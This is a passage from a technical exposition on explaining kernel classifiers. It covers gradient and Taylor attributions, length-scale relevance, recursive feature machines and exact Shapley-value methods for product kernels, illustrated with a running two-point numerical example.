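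The zero for the second feature is defensible because changing x₂ can change the size of the score (it is 0.69 at (3, 1)) but never its sign. The 1.70 comes from extending the slope at the boundary in a straight line for two units. Over those two units, the actual score rises to 0.63 at about x₁ = 2.2 and then falls to 0.42 at x₁ = 3. The input (1.5, 2), between the boundary and the peak, has almost the same score, 0.39, but the Taylor split gives it (0.43, 0). So the method can give two inputs with nearly equal scores very different contributions because one is further from the boundary.

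The choice of boundary point matters too. Bach and colleagues suggest drawing a line from x to an input of the opposite class and using the point where it crosses the boundary. The line from x to b crosses at (1, 4/3), which gives (2.65, 0), a total over six times the score. They also allow averaging over several boundary points, but that wouldn't help much here because both points give totals far too high.

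A wider kernel nearly removes the problem. With γ = 0.01, the Gaussian classifier is nearly linear over this range, x has a score of 1.96, and the split from (1, 2) is (2.00, 0). Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the whole line from r to x, which makes the contributions add up for any smooth score.

Bach and colleagues offer visual evidence for the Taylor split. They trained a classifier with a kernel similar to the Gaussian to detect whether an image contained a polygon, with circles as distractors, and traced the contributions back to the pixels. Areas near polygons got positive values, areas near circles got weakly negative ones, and empty areas got values close to zero. This supports the signs and locations of the contributions but not their totals, because they divided the map by its largest absolute value, which would hide a fourfold overall error.

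### Length scales

The methods so far explain one score at a time. To find out which features a kernel classifier uses in general, many people look at the kernel's own parameters. A Gaussian kernel can have a separate length scale ℓⱼ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²).

As ℓⱼ grows towards infinity, feature j stops affecting the kernel. Training can fit the length scales along with the other parameters, and a common practice called automatic relevance determination then treats 1/ℓⱼ as the relevance of feature j.

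Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, show that inverse length scales can be a very misleading measure of relevance. (A Gaussian process is a probabilistic version of kernel ridge regression.) They simulated a target as the sum of eight sine functions, one per input, plus noise. The functions ranged from almost straight lines to a full wave, and they scaled each to have the same variance, so all eight inputs were equally relevant. They fitted the model to 300 points in each of 200 simulated data sets. The inverse length scales made the inputs with nearly linear effects look far less important than those with wavy ones.

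With the wide kernel above (γ = 0.01), both features have a length scale of 10, but the first determines almost the entire score. A very wide bump is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the classifier can produce a nearly linear score if the dual coefficients, here about ±50, are large enough to make up for the tiny differences in similarity. A short length scale therefore indicates curvature as much as importance. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) add in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* that the data determine only the ratio between the length scales and the kernel's overall magnitude, which makes the length scales themselves noisy.

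They propose measuring how the predictions change instead. One of their measures changes a feature slightly at every training point and averages the resulting change in the predictive distribution. The other averages how much the mean prediction varies as the feature ranges over its plausible values given the other features. On the eight sine functions with normally distributed inputs, both measures rated all the inputs about equally. With uniformly distributed inputs, they still rated the inputs with wavier functions higher, though by less than the length scales did. Piironen and Vehtari's method, which measures how closely a model without one input can match the full model's predictions, rated the eight inputs about equally even when they were uniformly distributed.

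None of this is an argument against fitting separate length scales, which often improves predictions. They just aren't a reliable ranking.

### Sensitivity maps and feature elimination

Averaging gradients over many inputs can also give an overall measure of each feature's relevance. *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2011) uses this approach to summarise kernel classifiers of brain scans. The main choice is whether to square the derivatives before averaging. The plain average keeps the sign, but positive and negative derivatives can cancel. For the score x₁x₂ with inputs spread evenly around zero, the average derivative for each feature is zero, although the score depends on both features. Squaring prevents this cancellation but loses the sign.

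Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues compared signed and squared gradient maps in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*. Six people watched a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel had to separate "left or right" from "both or neither", an exclusive-or problem. The researchers trained it on three people at a time and compared the maps from the two halves of the group. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.78 for squared maps of each class, but only 0.36 for signed maps. They then grouped the scans in each class into clusters with similar gradients and made a signed map for each cluster. This raised the correlations to between 0.53 and 0.61, and the clusters largely matched the original four conditions. A signed summary of a nonlinear classifier may therefore need several maps.

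The map of squared derivatives also depends on the inputs at which we take the gradients. In the Gaussian running example, the gradient is (0.31, 0) at both training points, a and b, so the map is about (0.10, 0). The second feature seems irrelevant because both points have x₂ = 1, where the score is flat in that direction. At x, however, the score is slightly more sensitive to the second feature than to the first.

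Recursive feature elimination ranks features by removing them. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, introduced it to find small sets of genes that distinguish cancerous from normal tissue. With a linear support vector machine it has three steps:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Remove the feature with the smallest squared weight.
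3. Retrain on the remaining features, and repeat.

Retraining matters because the weight of one gene can change a lot when a correlated gene is removed. On a colon cancer data set, the method reached 98 percent accuracy with four genes, compared with 86 percent for the baseline. The method is therefore good for finding a short list of genes that predicts well, but a gene removed early may only have been redundant.

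For other kernels, the original features have no weights, so the second step removes the feature whose deletion from the kernel changes ‖w‖² = Σᵢₖ βᵢβₖk(xᵢ, xₖ) the least, keeping the dual coefficients fixed. In the Gaussian running example, deleting the first feature lowers ‖w‖² from 2.31 to 0 and deleting the second has no effect, so the method would drop the second feature first. After retraining, the scores of a and b are unchanged, but the score of x rises from 0.42 to 0.69. As with the sensitivity map, a feature can look irrelevant on the training data and still affect a new input.

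### Recursive feature machines

Most of the measures above leave the trained classifier as it is. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, feed the measure back into the kernel. They use the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Its diagonal contains the average squared derivative of each feature, as in a squared sensitivity map. Off-diagonal entries show which features' derivatives tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the score changes most.

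A recursive feature machine uses this matrix to measure distance in the kernel, replacing ‖x − x′‖² with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′). The algorithm is:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary kernel.
2. Fit a kernel regression to the labels.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function at the training points and make it the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Later versions often raise the matrix to a power in step 3. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives ½ as the usual choice.

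On the running example, the first kernel regression gives the same function as the support vector machine, with a score of 0.42 for x. The AGOP has about 0.10 in its top left entry and zeros elsewhere, so the second feature no longer affects the kernel. The next fit gives x a score of 1.73, close to the linear classifier's 2. In the third fit, the score drops to 0.79 because updating M changes the kernel's overall width as well as the balance between features. The example has too little data to determine which round is best. In practice, people usually keep the round that performs best on validation data.

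Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 121 tabular classification data sets with a Laplace kernel, which uses the distance between points where the Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance. Average accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the same kernel without feature learning and 82.0 percent for random forests, which had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison. They also trained it on 553 pictures of planes and trucks in which the colour of a small star in the corner indicated the class. Test accuracy was 55.8 percent after the first fit and rose to 100 percent after several rounds, by which point the matrix had concentrated on the star. The algorithm therefore strengthens whatever features predict the label, even if they are unrelated to the objects being classified.

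That makes the AGOP useful for detecting when a model relies on the wrong features. In the same work, the AGOP of a neural network trained to detect lipstick in photographs highlighted the eyes. The network's accuracy was 91 percent. It fell by only 4 percentage points when everyone's lips were replaced with those of one person, but by 27 points when the eyes were replaced.

The main successor for tabular data is *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It fits a quick recursive feature machine to a sample of the data, splits the data in half along the top eigenvector of the AGOP, and repeats this until no part has more than a set number of examples, typically 60,000. It then trains a separate machine on each part. Splitting makes the method fast enough for large data sets and lets different parts rely on different features. In one simulation, the target depended on three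 features when x₀ was positive and on three others when it was not. The model split on x₀ and found the right three features on each side, whereas a single AGOP would have included all seven, including x₀.

On the TALENT benchmark, the model had the lowest error of 32 methods across 100 regression data sets and ranked third across 200 classification data sets. A kernel model can therefore compete with the best tabular methods and provide its own relevance measure.

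Whether the measure is a good explanation is less clear. Beaglehole and colleagues check it mainly by asking whether the features make sense. For California house prices the top feature was longitude, which fits the higher prices near the coast. For breast cancer it was the average number of concave points in a cell nucleus, a known sign of malignancy. They also infer from the top eigenvector that benign cells have less uniform compactness than malignant ones, which doesn't follow. For a linear score the AGOP is wwᵀ, so in the four-point suppressor example it is

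[1 −1; −1 1]

The feature that contains only noise looks as important as the one that contains the signal. The AGOP describes what the model responds to, and the cells may be quite different. A comparison with Shapley values and other importance scores is left for future work.

Some theory suggests that the AGOP can become reliable with fewer examples than the predictions need. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) study targets that depend on d features only through a few directions. Suppose the target is z + z³, where z is one weighted sum of the features. Kernel ridge regression needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the cubic part. But the linear part is enough to reveal the direction, and they prove that the AGOP recovers it from about d^(1+δ) examples, for any δ between 0 and 1, when the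 predictions may still be poor. The proof assumes that features are +1 or −1 and that the directions spread over many features, so it doesn't cover a target that depends on only two or three features, which is the case most people looking for relevant features have in mind.

The low-degree part must also contain every relevant direction. If the target is a pure product of several features, a fit that has learned only the linear part reveals none of them. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) notes more generally that the AGOP can reveal a feature only if the fitted function already depends on it.

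*AGOP-IxG* (2026) returns to single predictions, using the AGOP to filter the gradient at each input. The method did well on synthetic tasks, but on real data neither it nor any of the four methods it was compared with was consistently best in a test that removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. The filter may also discard a feature that matters at a particular input. In the running example, multiplying the gradient at x, (−0.40, −0.42), by the AGOP from the training points removes the second feature completely, although lowering that feature from 2 to 1 would raise the score of x by more than half.

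## Shapley values for kernel classifiers

With a Gaussian kernel, no part of the score belongs to a single feature, but Shapley values can still divide the score exactly. They depend heavily on the choice of value function v, which sets the score when some features are absent. The Gaussian classifier in the running example gives x = (3, 2) a score of 0.42. If absent features take the value 0, the Shapley values are (1.02, 0). If they take the value 1, the mean of the training points, the Shapley values become (0.55, −0.14). Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0 in the first case because both training points have the value 1 for it, and 0 and 2 are equally far from 1.

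The methods below are mainly for product kernels, which multiply one factor per feature: k(xᵢ, x) = kᵢ₁ × … × kᵢ_d, where kᵢⱼ is the similarity between training example i and the input x on feature j alone.

### Averaging over the data

Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, fill in absent features from the data, as the marginal and conditional Shapley values of linear models do. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel generates.) The obvious way to do this is to build many artificial inputs, run the classifier on each and average the scores. Their shortcut uses the fact that the score is an inner product, w·Φ(x), plus a bias. The average of w·Φ(x) over many inputs is w times the average of Φ(x), which is known as a kernel mean embedding. For the marginal version this gives

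v(S) = b₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ k_S(xᵢ, x) · (1/n) Σₗ k_R(xᵢ, xₗ),

where k_S multiplies the factors of the present features and k_R those of the rest. The first similarity compares training example i with the input on the present features. The average after it is the example's typical similarity to the training set on the absent ones.

The conditional version replaces the equal weights 1/n with weights qₗ that favour training examples similar to x on the present features:

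q = (K_S + nηI)⁻¹ k_S(X, x).

Here K_S contains the similarities between training examples on the present features, k_S(X, x) contains their similarities to x, and η > 0 stabilises the result. These are the weights of a kernel ridge regression that predicts the embedding of the absent features from the present ones, so the method doesn't require estimating a probability density.

In the running example, the marginal values are (0.55, −0.14), and the conditional estimate, with η close to zero, is (0.40, 0.02). The difference comes entirely from the weights. When only feature 1 is present, its value of 3 isn't very similar to either training value, 2 or 0, so the weights add up to 0.54 instead of 1. This lowers the estimated score from 0.69 to 0.37, even though feature 2 never varies in the data and so its value isn't uncertain. With plenty of training data near the input, the weights should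 add up to nearly 1, but for unusual inputs the shrinkage could be mistaken for an effect of the features.

RKHS-SHAP then computes the Shapley values by a weighted regression on coalitions, as the general-purpose method Kernel SHAP does. (The "kernel" in Kernel SHAP refers to the regression weights, not to kernel classifiers.) With many features, RKHS-SHAP still has to sample coalitions, so the embeddings reduce the computation for each value of v but not the number of values needed.

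The supplement to *RKHS-SHAP* extends the conditional version to kernels that aren't products, such as the polynomial kernel. The analyst then has to specify a separate kernel for each subset of features, and the estimates may be less accurate.

Chau and Hu's paper also proves that similar inputs get similar attributions. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ, if no feature differs by more than √δ between x and x′, the marginal Shapley values satisfy

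|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|² ≤ 4‖f‖² (1 − exp(−dδ/2ℓ²)).

The conditional bound has the same form but is looser when the distribution of the absent features changes quickly with the present ones. In the running example, ‖f‖² is 2.31. If both features of x increase by 0.1, the bound allows each contribution to change by up to 0.30, but the contribution of feature 1 changes by 0.07. With 100 features and the same length scale, the bound would allow a change of 1.25‖f‖, which is more than the largest possible score (excluding the bias). The result is therefore reassuring only for smooth models with few features, or with length scales that grow with the number of features.

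To test the accuracy of their estimated Shapley values, Chau and colleagues used banana-shaped data. The first feature is normally distributed with variance 10, and the second is (x₁² − 10)/b plus noise with variance 1, so a smaller b curves the band more. The target is (x₁² − 10)/b + x₂. They fitted kernel ridge regression to 3,000 points for values of b from 1 to 100 and compared the estimates with the true values given by formulas.

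For marginal Shapley values, RKHS-SHAP and Kernel SHAP were equally accurate because they do the same calculation in a different order. RKHS-SHAP was much faster. For conditional Shapley values, RKHS-SHAP was more accurate at every value of b than a method that assumes normally distributed features.

Only the small-b cases of that second result are good evidence, because the formula for the true conditional values assumes that the expected target given x₂ is 2x₂. This is nearly right at b = 1, where the curve contributes a variance of 200 to the second feature and the noise contributes 1. At b = 100, the curve contributes only 0.02, so the second feature is almost pure noise and the expected target is about 1.02x₂.

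Once the value function v is fixed, Shapley values are linear in the dual coefficients. Chau and colleagues use this to penalise one feature's squared Shapley values in the training objective. They tested the penalty on data with five features, where the fourth and fifth had a correlation of 0.9. Penalising the fifth feature's conditional Shapley values also pushed those of the fourth towards zero. When they penalised the marginal values instead, the model could still use the same information through the fourth feature, which would defeat the purpose if the fifth were a sensitive attribute.

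### Replacing a factor by 1

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, use no data to fill in absent features. Their method, PKeX-Shapley, replaces the kernel factor of an absent feature by 1:

v(S) = b₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ Π_{j in S} kᵢⱼ.

For each coalition, the classifier keeps the same training examples and coefficients but compares the examples with the input only on the features in the coalition. This seems a natural way for a similarity-based model to ignore the other features. The bias doesn't affect the Shapley values because it adds the same amount to every coalition.

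In the running example, a and b have coefficients of 1.157 and −1.157. Feature 1 has a factor of 0.607 for a and 0.011 for b, and feature 2 has a factor of 0.607 for both. The four coalitions have these values:

| Present features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 0.69 |
| Feature 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.42 |

If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0.69 and feature 2 then contributes −0.27. If feature 2 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 1 then contributes 0.42. The averages are about (0.55, −0.14), the same as the marginal values. The match is a coincidence of this small, symmetric data set. The factor of feature 2 is exactly 1 at the value both training points share, and the two coefficients cancel when feature 1 is absent.

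Feature 2 had zero weight in the linear classifier, but it affects the score here because the Gaussian kernel multiplies the features' similarities instead of adding them. The point x differs from both training points by 1 in feature 2, which multiplies both similarities, and therefore the score, by 0.607.

Feature 2 contributes −0.14 because its value makes x less similar to the training inputs, which moves the score towards zero. This is not evidence for the negative class. The mirror image of x, (−1, 2), has a score of −0.42 and contributions of (−0.55, 0.14), so the same value of feature 2 counts in favour of the positive class there, again only by moving the score towards zero.

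Mohammadi and Chau give a larger example of this effect. They compared two samples of 20 variables using maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel measure of the difference between distributions, and divided the discrepancy among the variables. The ten variables that had the same distribution in both samples got consistently negative values rather than zero, because including them made all the points less similar to each other and so diluted the difference.

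The factor-1 rule also gives a decomposition of the score into one component per subset of features. Writing each factor as 1 + (kᵢⱼ − 1) and multiplying out gives the component for a subset T:

f_T(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Π_{j in T} (kᵢⱼ − 1).

In the running example, the component for feature 1 is 0.69, the one for feature 2 is 0, and their interaction is −0.27. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved, which again gives 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55 for feature 1 and −0.14 for feature 2.

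A removal operator turns a model into one that doesn't depend on certain features. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove that every set of removal operators gives an additive decomposition of this kind, and that every such decomposition comes from a set of removal operators. So the decomposition that Mohammadi and colleagues say their rule "uniquely determines" is unique only for that rule, and another rule would determine a different one.

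The factor-1 values also restore the table of training examples and features that a product kernel seemed to rule out:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (label +1) | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.73 |
| b (label −1) | +0.92 | +0.23 | +1.15 |
| Feature's contribution | +0.55 | −0.14 | +0.42 |

No Gaussian factor exceeds 1, so a positive example can only lower a feature's contribution and a negative example can only raise it. Compared with a perfect match to every example, x loses some similarity to a and nearly all its similarity to b. The largest entry in the table therefore reflects how much x differs from b in feature 1.

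### The cost of exact values

With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so nobody can list them all. The product structure makes this unnecessary. Adding feature j to a coalition S multiplies each term of v(S) by kᵢⱼ, which changes the value by

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = Σᵢ βᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) Π_{l in S} kᵢₗ.

The Shapley weight depends only on the size of S, so we can group the coalitions by size:

φⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢ (kᵢⱼ − 1) Σ_q [q! (d − q − 1)! / d!] e_q.

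Here e_q is the elementary symmetric polynomial of degree q, which is the sum of all products of q factors chosen from those of the other features. If the other factors are z₁, z₂ and z₃, then e₀ = 1, e₁ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃, e₂ = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ and e₃ = z₁z₂z₃.

These sums are the coefficients of s⁰, s¹, s² and so on in the product (1 + z₁s)(1 + z₂s)(1 + z₃s). Multiplying in one factor updates at most d coefficients, so the whole product requires on the order of d² steps. Repeating this for every omitted feature would require on the order of d³ steps, but PKeX-Shapley stores the partial products from the left and from the right and reuses them. Computing all d Shapley values then requires on the order of d²n steps for n training examples, or dn per feature. Memory use also grows as d²n.

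Methods that recover the coefficients by interpolation look faster and work well for shallow decision trees, but they lose accuracy on kernel classifiers. With 50 features, the contributions from Mohammadi and colleagues' method summed to within 10⁻¹² of the correct total. The error was 0.01 for an interpolation version based on Fourier transforms and 28 billion for one based on Chebyshev points. With 1,000 features, Mohammadi and colleagues' method took 2.7 seconds per explanation.

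They also measured what sampling coalitions would cost in accuracy. They trained support vector regressions with a Gaussian kernel on 1,000 examples and estimated the same Shapley values by regression on sampled coalitions. Their error measure adds up the relative errors of all the features:

| Features | Sampled coalitions | Summed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 0.005 |
| 50 | 200 | above 9 |
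| 50 | 10,000 | above 1 |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 0.05 |

They conclude that sampling is unreliable in high dimensions. But a summed error of 1 over 50 features averages 2 percent per feature, which would be good enough for most explanations. With 200 sampled coalitions, the average error is about 18 percent, which might change the order of the features. The sampler was a fairly strong baseline, since it drew coalitions in complementary pairs. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that such pairing gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every pairwise interaction.

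Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, replace the sum over coalitions with an integral. Suppose that each of the other features is present with probability t, independently. For a single training example, the expected factor of feature l is then 1 − t + t·kᵢₗ, and averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley weights:

φᵢⱼ = (kᵢⱼ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π_{l≠j} (1 − t + t·kᵢₗ) dt.

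With two features, the integral is (1 + kᵢₗ)/2, and multiplying it by the dual coefficients gives the entries in the table above. In general, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so evaluating it at d/2 points (rounded up) is enough to compute the integral exactly. Fewer points often suffice if a small error is acceptable, and the method calculates the required number in advance.

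On a survival model with 396,065 features, computing exact Shapley values took about five minutes per explanation on a GPU. Allowing an error of 10⁻⁶ reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors or the error from using a limited sample of background data.

### Two exact answers for the same kernel

"Exact" means exact for a given value function. Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, present another exact method, SVERAD, for Gaussian kernels with binary features. They apply it to drug discovery, where each feature records whether a molecule contains a certain substructure. For each support vector, they divide the value of its kernel with the input among the features. They then add up each feature's shares across the support vectors, weighted by the dual coefficients.

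For a nonempty coalition their value function is the same as the factor-1 rule, but they set the value of the empty coalition to 0, whereas a product of no factors is 1. Their example compares 10010 with 10111. Two features are present in both vectors, two are present in only one, and one is absent from both. They set the kernel's width so that each difference multiplies the kernel by e^(−½), which makes its value e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The two rules divide it like this:

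| | Factor-1 rule | SVERAD |
|---|---|---|
| Each shared feature | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each differing feature | −0.316 | −0.066 |
| Feature absent from both | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.632 | 0.368 |

SVERAD assigns 0.25 more to each of the four features present in at least one vector. This is because the two value functions, after subtracting the value of the empty coalition from each, differ by a game in which every nonempty coalition is worth 1. The players in that game are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the 1 equally. PolySHAP points out that subtracting v(∅) from every coalition leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but SVERAD changes v(∅) alone, which changes all of them.

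The constant goes only to features present in at least one of the vectors, so the result depends on the coding. If we swap the meaning of 0 and 1 for every feature, the Gaussian kernel doesn't change, but only one feature is now present in both vectors, and three features share the constant of 1. The attribution of each differing feature changes from −0.066 to +0.017, and the two features that each got 0.25 now get 0.

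The difference between the two methods remains in a complete support vector machine, even though both divide the same quantity, f(x) − b₀. The dual coefficients add up to zero (Σαᵢyᵢ = 0), so the value of the empty coalition is b₀ + Σβᵢ = b₀ under the factor-1 rule and b₀ + 0 with SVERAD. The shares of the support vectors' constants would also cancel if every constant were divided among the same features. But each constant is divided among the features present in the input or the support vector, and these vary from one support vector to the next.

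For example, take two training points, (1, 1, 0) with label +1 and (1, 0, 1) with label −1, and explain the score of the first. The coefficients are ±1.58, the bias is 0 and the score is 1. The contributions are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-1 rule | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVERAD | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

Feature 1 has the same value in both training points and in the input, yet SVERAD assigns it about a quarter of the score. Feature 3 helps to distinguish the positive point from the negative one, but its SVERAD contribution is slightly negative. The SVERAD and factor-1 values are both exact, and each set adds up to 1. The factor-1 values seem more sensible here, but they treat missing and present substructures as equally informative, which a chemist may not want.

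The choice of reference also affects the results of Mastropietro and colleagues' main application. They trained a support vector machine on 5,487 features to distinguish compounds that bind to the adenosine A3 receptor from randomly selected ones, and it was 93 percent accurate. They converted the contributions to log-odds, which only rescales them and shifts the bias. For active compounds, the substructures present added 11.65 on average to a starting value of −4.61, and the absent ones subtracted 1.79. For the random compounds, present substructures added 1.46 and absent ones almost nothing.

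So the features slightly opposed the correct prediction for random compounds, which came from the starting value. Mastropietro and colleagues call this an expected value, but it is the rescaled bias and not an average over any compounds. A starting value already on the inactive side leaves little for the features to explain. (Their comparison with Kernel SHAP, which found low correlations, also involved two different value functions.)

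### Attributions with a variance

A Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over functions instead of a single score function, so the Shapley values are uncertain too. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) derive the distribution of these values in *Explaining the Uncertain*. The Shapley values are a fixed linear function of the coalition values, φ = Av, so if the coalition values are jointly normal with mean m and covariance matrix C, the Shapley values are jointly normal with mean Am and covariance matrix ACAᵀ. The paper's method, GP-SHAP, estimates m and C with conditional mean embeddings, but the formula also holds for other ways of averaging over absent features.

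In the running example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and the Gaussian kernel as its covariance, and we observe values of exactly +1 at a and −1 at b. The mean function is then the same as the support vector machine's score. Filling in absent features from the two training points gives:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of x | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Contribution of feature 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
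| Contribution of feature 2 | −0.14 | 0.61 |

With two training points, even the signs of the contributions are very uncertain, which the support vector machine's attribution doesn't show.

The variances of the two features' contributions, 0.55 and 0.37, describe how uncertain each contribution is. Their sum differs from the score's total variance of 0.86 because the contributions are correlated. If we instead use the variance of the score as the value function, the Shapley values are 0.57 and 0.30, which divide the total variance between the features.

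GP-SHAP has to go through the coalitions or sample them. PKeX-Shapley gives exact mean values quickly but doesn't extend easily to variances. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, get both by restricting the kernel. FANOVA stands for functional analysis of variance, which writes a function as a sum of single-feature effects and interactions. They take a kernel that adds up products over all subsets of features, after adjusting each feature's factor:

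k̃(u, u′) = k(u, u′) − ∫k(u, s)p(s)ds ∫k(u′, s)p(s)ds / ∬k(s, t)p(s)p(t)ds dt.

This makes every effect and interaction average to zero under an input density p. The value of a coalition is the sum of the components that involve only its members, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the components that include it. Computing the exact mean and variance with elementary symmetric polynomials then takes on the order of nd² steps. The PKeX-Shapley paper, which shares three authors with this one, specifies that this step count is for one feature.

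With 22 features, the method took 0.62 seconds, while computing the mean alone by listing the coalitions took over 2,600 seconds. In a model of buildings' energy use, two features had similar mean contributions for one building, but one contribution was much more uncertain. Sampling from the joint distribution gives the probability that one feature matters more than the other.

### Whether a factor of 1 is a baseline

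As Mohammadi and colleagues say, the contributions can be computed under the factor-1 rule without a background distribution, sampling or density estimation, but they still add up to a difference from a reference score. For a Gaussian kernel, a feature's factor is 1 when the input and the training example have the same value for that feature. An absent feature is therefore treated as matching every training example at once, which no actual input could do unless all the examples shared one value for that feature.

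In a support vector machine the reference score is the bias, but kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes do not constrain the sum of the coefficients, so their reference score can differ from the average target. Suppose we give b a target of 0 instead of −1 and fit the two points exactly, without a bias. The reference score is then the sum of the coefficients, 0.88, although the average target is 0.5. The input x has a score of 0.37. Its contributions are (−0.21, −0.29) under the factor-1 rule, while the marginal values are (0.09, −0.22), so the two methods give feature 1 opposite signs.

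The classifier doesn't determine the number 1, either. In the original support vector machine, we could treat an absent feature as matching nothing and set its factor to 0. The reference score would still be the bias, but only the full coalition's score would differ from it, so the contributions would be (0.21, 0.21). We could also double the factor of feature 1 and halve that of feature 2 without changing the kernel or the classifier, but replacing absent factors by 1 would then give (0.90, −0.48). Gaussian factors have a natural scale because they equal 1 for identical values, but the factors of other kernels may not have one.

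For the product kernel with factors 1 + xᵢⱼxⱼ, a factor is 1 exactly when xⱼ = 0, so the supposedly baseline-free rule is identical to using the zero vector as the baseline. The FANOVA kernel also has an implicit reference, the background distribution p. Its components average to zero under p, so if p treats the features as independent, dropping the components that involve absent features is the same as averaging those features out. Whoever designs the kernel chooses p before there is any prediction to explain.

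Speed is no longer a good reason to accept the factor-1 rule, because the integral method in QuadraSHAP also works with a baseline r. An absent feature's factor is then kⱼ(xᵢⱼ, rⱼ), so each term is still a product. Using a single baseline takes about as much computation as using a factor of 1, and averaging over 100 background inputs takes about 100 times as much.

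## Comparing exact attributions with post hoc methods

The calculations so far use the classifier's formula. Most people who explain a prediction instead use a post hoc method, which only requires running the trained model or taking its gradient. Nearly all the popular post hoc methods reduce to wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) on a linear score, but they give the same input different contributions on the Gaussian classifier, sometimes with different signs.

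### How the methods work

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the score's partial derivative with respect to that feature, giving xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x). It implicitly uses a baseline of zero. For any other baseline r, gradient times difference replaces the factor xⱼ with xⱼ − rⱼ.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(r + t(x − r)) dt.

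At every point on the line, the contributions together grow at the same rate as the score, so they add up to f(x) − f(r).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was designed mainly for neural networks. It starts with the score as the relevance of the output unit and passes relevance back one layer at a time. If unit j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to unit k in the next layer, a common rule gives it the relevance

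Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σₗ aₗwₗₖ)] Rₖ.

The sum over l includes the bias, and a small ε keeps the denominator away from zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones et al., 2026) describes several variants, including one that passes back only the positive terms.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the version for tabular data, which has four steps:

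1. Divide each feature's range into boxes, by default at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Sample points u₁, …, uₙ from all the boxes and compute their scores.
3. Code each point as a list z of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every feature that falls in the same box as the input's value.
4. Fit a linear function g of z to the scores, giving more weight to points near the input.

The fit minimises

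Σᵢ πᵢ (f(uᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g), with πᵢ = exp(−‖uᵢ − x‖²/(2ν²)),

where ν is the bandwidth and Ω an optional penalty. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Kernel SHAP also fits a linear function, but to coalitions of features. It minimises

Σ_S π(S) [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{j in S} φⱼ]², with π(S) = (d − 1) / [(d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)].

The weighting π(S) is the "kernel" in the method's name. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match v exactly on both. With these weights, the coefficients φⱼ are the Shapley values of v if the regression includes every coalition. When there are many features, the software samples coalitions. It fills in absent features with values from a background sample.

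### What they give on a linear score

| Method | Result on w·x + b₀ | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) | None |
| Integrated gradients | wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) | None |
| LRP | wⱼxⱼ | Rule above with ε = 0; the bias keeps its own share |
| Kernel SHAP | wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) | r is the mean of the background sample |
| LIME | wⱼ | No boxes, large sample |

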